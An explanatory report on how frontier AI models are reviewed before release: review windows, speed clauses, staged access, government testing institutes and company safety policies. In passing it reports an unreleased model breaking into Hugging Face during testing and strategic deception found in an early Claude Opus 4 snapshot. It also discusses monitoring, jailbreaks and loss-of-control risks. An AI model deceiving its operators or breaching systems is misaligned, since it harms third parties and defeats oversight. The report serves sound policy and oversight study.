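# Reviewing large AI models before release: review windows, speed clauses and staged access

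## What a pre-release review is and where the obligations came from

A pre-release review examines an AI model's dangers and safeguards, and should take place before the model becomes widely available. It covers the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reviewers try to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, whether its safeguards hold up under deliberate attack, and whether it is likely to deceive the people operating it. The company that built the model does much of this work, and external evaluators do the rest. Those evaluators include two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which changed its name in 2026.

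Much of the disagreement about these reviews concerns time. A company with a finished model wants to sell it before a rival catches up, and a tester who gets the model two weeks before launch can run only a limited number of experiments. The US government's latest response, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, sets up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days.

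### Why release is the moment for a check

Before release, only a few people have access to the model. If a tester discovers that an odd phrasing bypasses its safeguards, the company can retrain the model or add a filter before anyone outside learns of the weakness. After release, the company has to fix the flaw while anyone who has heard of the trick can try it. Release also gives access to more people who would exploit a flaw. If one user in 100,000 would do so, there would be about a thousand such people among 100 million customers, but almost certainly none among 200 testers.

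How much a company can fix after release depends on how it releases the model. Many companies keep the model on their own servers and let customers send it requests. These companies can still patch the model or switch it off, although they cannot undo what customers have already done with it. Other companies publish the weights, the numerical parameters that are learned in training and determine the model's responses. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model on private hardware and train the safeguards out of it. If the company later deletes its own copy, the downloaded copies remain. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, urged the federal government to set criteria for which models need testing before their developers make the weights widely available.

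Some dangers arise before release, though. Thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model, and the company's own staff may already be using it on internal systems. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed loss of control among the new institute's testing priorities, with examples such as a model that deceives its human operators or copies itself. Those abilities matter as soon as the model runs anywhere. The advantage of tying a review to release is that release is easy to identify. It has a date and the company has to decide on it, whereas training produces a series of intermediate versions with no obvious point at which to stop and examine one.

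The word "release" also covers more than one step. After a company trains a model, its own staff begin to use it. The company may then give trusted partners access before the public. A security firm, for instance, might use the time to fix software before attackers have the same tool. General access follows, when any customer or member of the public can use the model. The company may publish the model's weights on the same day as general access, later, or never.

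A pre-release review usually takes place before general access or open-weight publication, whichever happens first. It normally follows most of the training and may overlap with internal use. Practice varies on whether the review comes before partner access. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that under the order of June 2026, the government's 30-day window ends before the model is released to other trusted partners. A company can also make partner access part of the review by admitting successively larger groups and learning from each before admitting the next, which is known as staged release. A claim that outsiders tested a model "before release" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which stage of release the testing preceded.

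### Five parts of a review

Five facts are enough to describe any of these reviews: what triggers it, who carries it out and with what access, how long it lasts, what it can lead to, and what happens if time runs out.

The trigger is the test that decides whether a model needs a review. It may be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually given in floating-point operations, or FLOP), the company's revenue, or a measured ability of the model. The June 2026 order uses ability, defining a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Other frameworks set different triggers.

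Reviewers also differ in how much access they get. Testers with an ordinary customer account can find out what the public could do with the model. If they get a version without safeguards, they can find out what the model is capable of, which better predicts what happens once someone breaks the safeguards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, says developers frequently give the center models without safeguards (NIST, 2026).

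The review window is the period set aside for the review, with a defined start and a maximum or minimum length. Testers get less time if the window opens when the company sends a notice than if it opens when they can log in. Possible outcomes include a private report, a passage in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, capabilities and safeguards), conditions on the release, and a ban.

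Finally, the default determines whether a model can be released if the reviewer has not finished in time. Under release by default, the developer may go ahead, while under hold by default, the developer must wait until the reviewer is done. A speed clause is a rule that limits the length of a review and sets what happens if it overruns. The phrase is descriptive, not a settled legal term.

An invented case shows how the parts work together. A company, Northlight, has trained a model, Heron, with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

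6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

The law in Northlight's country requires a review above 10^26, so Heron needs one. If Heron had been trained on half the text, the figure would have been 9 × 10^25 and the law would not have required a review, even if the resulting model had been nearly as dangerous.

The reviewer is a government institute. It gets remote access to two versions of Heron, one with safeguards and one without, but not to the weights. Its window is 20 working days from the first successful login. It may clear the model, require a repair, or restrict Heron to trusted partners. On day 12 the testers find a way round the safeguards. Northlight patches it on day 15, so some of the earlier results describe a version that no one will use. By day 20 the testers have finished the hacking tests, but the biology tests need another week.

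With the same model and the same evidence, the outcome depends on the default. Under release by default, Northlight may launch Heron on day 21, and the biology results arrive after it already has customers. If the default is to hold, Northlight waits and loses sales each day, while the institute has no deadline to make it hurry.

Suppose the institute can only give advice. Northlight may then launch on day 21, or even on day 3, regardless of any written review window. A purely advisory review amounts to release by default, even if no document contains the phrase. Most of what the British and American governments set up between 2023 and 2025 was advisory.

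### Company policy, agreement and law

An obligation to hold a review can come from a company's own policy, a voluntary agreement or law, and the practical difference is who can cancel the obligation.

A company policy is the company's own published promise to run certain tests before launch and act on the results. The company can rewrite it, though this might hurt its reputation. A voluntary agreement is made with a government, so backing out would disappoint that government as well as the public. Still, a company that signs a non-binding memorandum can leave without a penalty. A company cannot opt out of a law and may face sanctions for breaking it. Some laws are more durable than others, because repealing a statute takes a legislature, while a president alone can revoke an executive order.

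Executive Order 14409 mixes these sources. It is a legal instrument, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes the order's aim as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. Federal agencies have to build the review, but companies may decline to take part. Ropes & Gray warn clients not to overestimate that freedom, since voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become the expected standard, and a company that stays out may come under informal pressure. This is a lawyer's forecast about a new scheme, but the history since 2023 gives it some support.

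### From promises to testing agreements, 2023 to 2025

In the United States, the obligations began as voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) specified that independent experts would carry out part of the testing and that it would cover biological and cyber risks. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

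The promise contained only two of the five parts, a loose trigger and a rough description of the reviewers. Fist (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that an accompanying document limited the commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this excluded a model that only equalled the best one on the market, and the threshold rose every time somebody released a stronger system. The announcement specified neither how long testing would last nor what result would stop a launch.

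President Biden added a legal duty on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to describe their training plans, the security around their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers. Until NIST wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The provisional threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Models supplied with safeguards were also covered, which was sensible because users often get round safeguards.

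This reporting duty applied even before release, since it covered training that a company had only planned. But it was weaker than a review. Companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis", and section 4.2 gave no agency a set period to examine a model or the power to hold it back, so a company that had filed its reports could launch when it liked.

The governments also needed people who could run tests themselves. In the same week, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, chiefly to evaluate the most advanced models. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November. Britain launched its own institute the next day at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, building on the four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK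 government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Governments and companies at the summit agreed to work together on testing models before and after deployment. Explaining why, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said of the companies, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework", as quoted in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

The UK AI Security Institute could test AI models but not block their release. According to its founding paper, it was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The UK government expected it to serve as an early warning system and to inform those who made the decisions. Its limited role had a scientific reason as well as a political one, since the paper acknowledged that tests might miss the limits of a model's abilities or fail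 to prove that its safeguards work. By 5 February 2024 the institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, had begun testing advanced systems before deployment.

The first American testing agreements followed on 29 August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that the memorandums were not legally binding. The agreements named an outside reviewer and promised it access, but NIST announced no minimum testing period and no power to delay a launch.

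On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of 78 actions he cancelled in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The legal duty under Order 14110 had lasted less than fifteen months. Voluntary testing outlasted it, and NIST still describes leading companies as voluntary partners who get help evaluating their most capable models before deployment.

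Both institutes changed their names that year. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with more emphasis on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said its work "won't change", but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced that the institute would not focus on bias, which had been among its testing priorities in 2023.

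The American institute became CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation but kept the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is an unusual task for a body that tests American products.

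The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, although most documents about its testing use the older name. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center's position inside the government is less stable. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the center was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.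 The last point needs qualifying, because NIST lists a CAISSI draft on measuring the extra help AI gives its users, open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

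## How companies review their own models before release

Since the government institutes can only advise, the company that built a model decides whether to release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a company policy describing how they make that decision. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. None of the three sets a minimum number of days for testing before a launch.

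### From capability tests to release

The companies do the work in much the same order. Staff first test what the model can do in dangerous fields, mainly biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research itself. They need to find the model's best performance, because an attacker will keep trying until something works. Testers call this elicitation. One simple technique is best-of-N sampling, in which the model attempts a task N times and the testers keep the best attempt. If a model succeeds once in every ten tries on average, the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

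1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A tester who runs the task once will therefore usually record a failure, even though an attacker with ten tries would probably succeed. Companies sometimes skip this step. In a 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

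The company then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team developing a new weapon could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred.

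These comparisons require considerable judgement. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because it believed they could miss new risks or signal danger too early. Its staff now have to argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold. In February 2026 the company admitted that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

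If a model crosses a threshold, the company must then check whether its safeguards work. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Its red-teamers look for jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards), and it pays outsiders who report them. How much testing is needed depends on who will get the model. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, safeguards for a general-access system had to pass intensive red-teaming, whereas access controls and monitoring were enough for the company's own staff and sufficiently trusted users.

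Staff then write up the evidence, and someone signs it off. At OpenAI, one report covers the model's capabilities and a second covers its safeguards. OpenAI explained in its 2025 framework update that the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company publishes its findings with each frontier release.

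Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before an external launch. Google DeepMind also applies this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical capability levels for AI research.

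At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and this officer and the chief executive make the final decisions on the company's risk assessments. So at all three companies, the people who approve a launch work for the business that will profit from it. Once they approve, the company publishes a system card and releases the model.

Without a minimum review period, management decides how long the review takes. In 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness there, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That is plausible for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for red-teaming, where a skilled person may need days to devise a new attack.

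Anthropic's early experience suggests that tight schedules affect the quality of evaluations. Its first policy required new evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late and said it had used the extra time for better elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the three-month cycle had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic had an interest in loosening its own deadline, but it disclosed the lapse itself, and such a short delay gave it little reason to invent an excuse.

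### OpenAI's trouble with Astra

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. A check at the point of release could not have prevented this, because the model was still being tested. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it had underestimated what the model could do. The company chooses its safeguards according to its estimate of a model's abilities, so if the estimate is too low, it will lack the safeguard that might have revealed the mistake.

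At about the same time, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached its highest threshold for hacking ability. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new form of monitoring for such training on its most capable models. The monitor samples every token the model processes, should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and uses roughly 20% more computing. On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building.

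The existing framework still governed Astra. After further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

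OpenAI's later statements place the checks earlier in development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

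It is less clear who carries out these checks. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists. Outsiders cannot tell from the framework which account is correct.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has gone furthest in separating its main risk assessment from the launch of a model. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. The report describes how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities, the safeguards, and Anthropic's reasons for thinking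 that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

A new model can therefore go on sale between two reports. If Anthropic released one the day after a coverage date and then used the longest intervals the policy allows, the model's first full Risk Report would come out about seven months later. The current report would be published after 30 days, and the next one six months after that. But when Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. Other models get a system card.

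The reports cover models that the company never releases, which a pre-release review can miss entirely. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report discusses two internal models. One resembles models that Anthropic had already announced. The other is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and will stay inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the company reviews models before its own staff start using them. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff may be using the model during that time.

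Anthropic's specialists write the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development and deployment plans can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, only after making that decision. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger its rivals' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

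Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days of receipt. If the board got a report on 1 March, the reviewers would have it by 8 March and their comments would be due by 7 April. By then the company would have made its decision, and customers would already be using the public models in the report. Nothing currently has to wait for the outside review, but Anthropic hopes to complete it before the board's review in future and may eventually require this.

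Reviewers must have experience with dangerous-capability tests and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed and may publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information. But unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic has to hold one only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions.

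"Highly capable" has a narrow meaning here. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to cross it. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research, with further acceleration likely. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain:

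3 × 3 = 9.

Developers usually achieve a ninefold gain in a year, so two years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Progress has doubled if they achieve that 81-fold gain in one year, which is far more than twice the usual gain.

Anthropic has rewritten the threshold that triggers this review more than once. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The July revision excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since it wants to detect a runaway process and level progress is not one, but the company is also deciding what triggers a review that it must undergo itself.

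The definition became important in November, when Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, but the rule on outside review, read literally, applies to a model that crosses the threshold, so the announcement to investors may not have triggered it. Even for a highly capable model, Anthropic could avoid the compulsory review by publishing a fuller report. That seems fair, since outsiders would then have the evidence themselves.

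Anthropic has accepted more scrutiny than this minimum. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, independently assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Why Anthropic gave up its release condition

The earlier, simpler policy, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Under this policy, the company reviewed its own models and had to hold them back by default, whatever competitors were doing.

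Version 3.0 ended that in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For instance, it recommends that developers of the most advanced models make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own.

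Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every developer, so one company cannot remove it by pausing. If a careful company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, those others set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to study the most advanced models and influence the rest of the industry. The world could then end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

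The argument depends on how far a pause would set a company back and how rivals would respond. A pause of several years might well push a company out of the race, but a pause of a few weeks would not, and most of the safeguards in question might take weeks or months to finish. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. If they all do, none of them has a firm commitment left, and they are partly creating the race that they each describe as a fact about the world.

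Anthropic has kept part of the old condition. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It has also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have good safeguards and its own are worse. Both promises require confident knowledge of what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. The policy does not require a delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

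People who follow these policies disagree about how much was lost. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. On this view, the old promise only looked binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, agrees that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place promises it will not follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on information Anthropic provides about itself.

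The critics have the stronger point about incentives, because even a promise that a company can revoke constrains it somewhat. Anthropic would previously have had to break or publicly change its policy to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It can now release one after explaining why the benefits outweigh the risks. Outsiders now learn more about the company's reasoning, but they no longer have a clear rule to judge its decisions against.

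### The 14-day wait and the pauses of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays that the policy did not require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps towards the legislation he wants from Congress. The delays affect different stages of a model's life cycle, and only one postpones a release.

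Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, and some launches have already slipped, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. While it lasts, the pause works like the default hold that Anthropic removed from its policy in February. Anthropic also decides when the classifiers are good enough.

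The second delay is to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if its progress on safety and security is not satisfactory by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. It moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work in recent months, is now moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

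Third, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one, faster than people can check the results. The wait does not restrict other internal uses, and it would not by itself stop Anthropic from selling the model during that time. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to commercial pressure. Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may get longer.

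The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these measures would slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

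Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, arrive at similar figures for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The gain is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model of how progress might accelerate, so their result is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide ranges. The estimates also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are delayed, not what Anthropic's staff achieve in the extra time, which was the stated purpose of the training delay.

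Critics who want a full stop think this is far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had raised a different objection in September, telling Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

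Adler's objection also applies to the November measures, since Anthropic chose them itself and can end them when it likes. But the measures weaken the company's own case against unilateral commitments. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same, even though Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

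### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common rule for these internal reviews is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). According to Amodei, the Accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly an employee's access.

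On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The Accord partly addresses Anthropic's worry about acting alone, because it binds several rivals to the same steps at once. It does less for pre-release review. A safety team or an auditor could examine a model before launch, but the two deadlines concern how a company organises itself, and neither requires anyone's approval before a launch. A company could hire its auditor in December and release a new model in mid-January, before the standards for its internal controls are due.

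## How outside testers get access before release

Outside testers have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a model is safe enough to sell. But they can examine only what the company gives them access to, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI can force a company to hand over a model. The two sides therefore have to agree on terms before testing starts. The public knows some of these terms in outline, but very few in detail.

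### What a testing agreement has to settle

Developers and outside testers have to choose which version of the model to test. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so testers who start early may examine a version that customers never use. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that snapshot, even internally. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to a flaw it had not yet fixed in the snapshot, and it later released the finished model. Testing early gave Anthropic time to act, but Apollo's results could not show how the finished model would behave.

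Developers also have to decide whether testers get a model with its safeguards on. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes tests of up to three configurations of the company's model: the model alone, the model with the filters customers would face, and a "helpful-only" variant that had not been trained to refuse requests. Meta used the helpful-only variant to measure biological and chemical capabilities, because a refusal doesn't show what a model knows. For comparison, Meta also tested rival models through their commercial interfaces. Claude Opus 4.8 refused so many of the biology and chemistry questions that Meta left out its results. Outside testers with only a customer account would have the same problem.

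CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A realistic test of whether a model could help build a weapon may draw on information that the company's staff are not cleared to see. In a classified facility, officials can run such a test without revealing the questions to the developer. The developer may then have to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence for it, which makes a flaw harder to fix.

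An agreement should also specify who may read the results. At CAISI, people outside the center's staff also read them. Evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Companies want to limit how widely this information is shared because they have secrets to protect, including the existence of unannounced models.

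The CAISI agreements do not require the developer to do anything about a bad result. NIST describes the agreements' purpose as sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand what AI can do.

NIST's announcement is much vaguer about the practical terms, which largely determine how much a test can find. Like the 2024 announcement, it sets no minimum testing time. It also has no rule about which version the developer must supply and no explanation of how either side can withdraw. Developers frequently remove safeguards for CAISI's tests, but NIST does not explain when they leave them on.

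### From two companies to five, and perhaps six

The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements of August 2024 are still in force, but CAISI has renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson confirming that the partnerships were continuing under "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding). NIST attributed the changes to directives from the commerce secretary and to America's AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy. It did not list the changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers gained or lost access.

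On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluation before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. According to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to probe "unexpected behaviours" and develop shared datasets and testing procedures. Axios noted that reports had emerged a day before the announcement that the administration was considering executive action to require clearance of new models. The timing may not be a coincidence, since a company facing that prospect might well see voluntary testing as less burdensome.

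By the time of the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST gave the total but did not list the models, so it is unclear how many different systems were tested or how many of the tests took place early enough to affect a launch.

That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement. In June the administration emailed Meta, urging it to submit its models, according to a New York Times report summarised in Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026). Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April. The company told Reuters that it was still "working through the details" and hoped to sign soon.

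It remains unclear whether Meta signed. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Meta representatives attended a White House meeting about the new federal testing framework later that summer, but that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Meta's account of how it approved Muse Spark 1.1 in July mentions a controlled deployment to a small group of external users before launch, but no government test. There may still have been one, since a company may leave a confidential test out of its public account. Meta later promised under the White House Accord to hire an auditor, but that is not evidence of an agreement with CAISI.

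CAISI agreements are voluntary, so the administration could only ask Meta to hand over a model. But earlier the same month, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. A company in Meta's position may reasonably doubt that it could refuse without consequences.

### Britain's access and the US-first request

UK AISI also depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), leading companies have let the institute test their models before release, and Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Microsoft has an agreement with the institute similar to its American one. Anthropic states on its website, under *Policy*, that it already submits its systems to both CAISI and UK AISI for evaluation before deployment.

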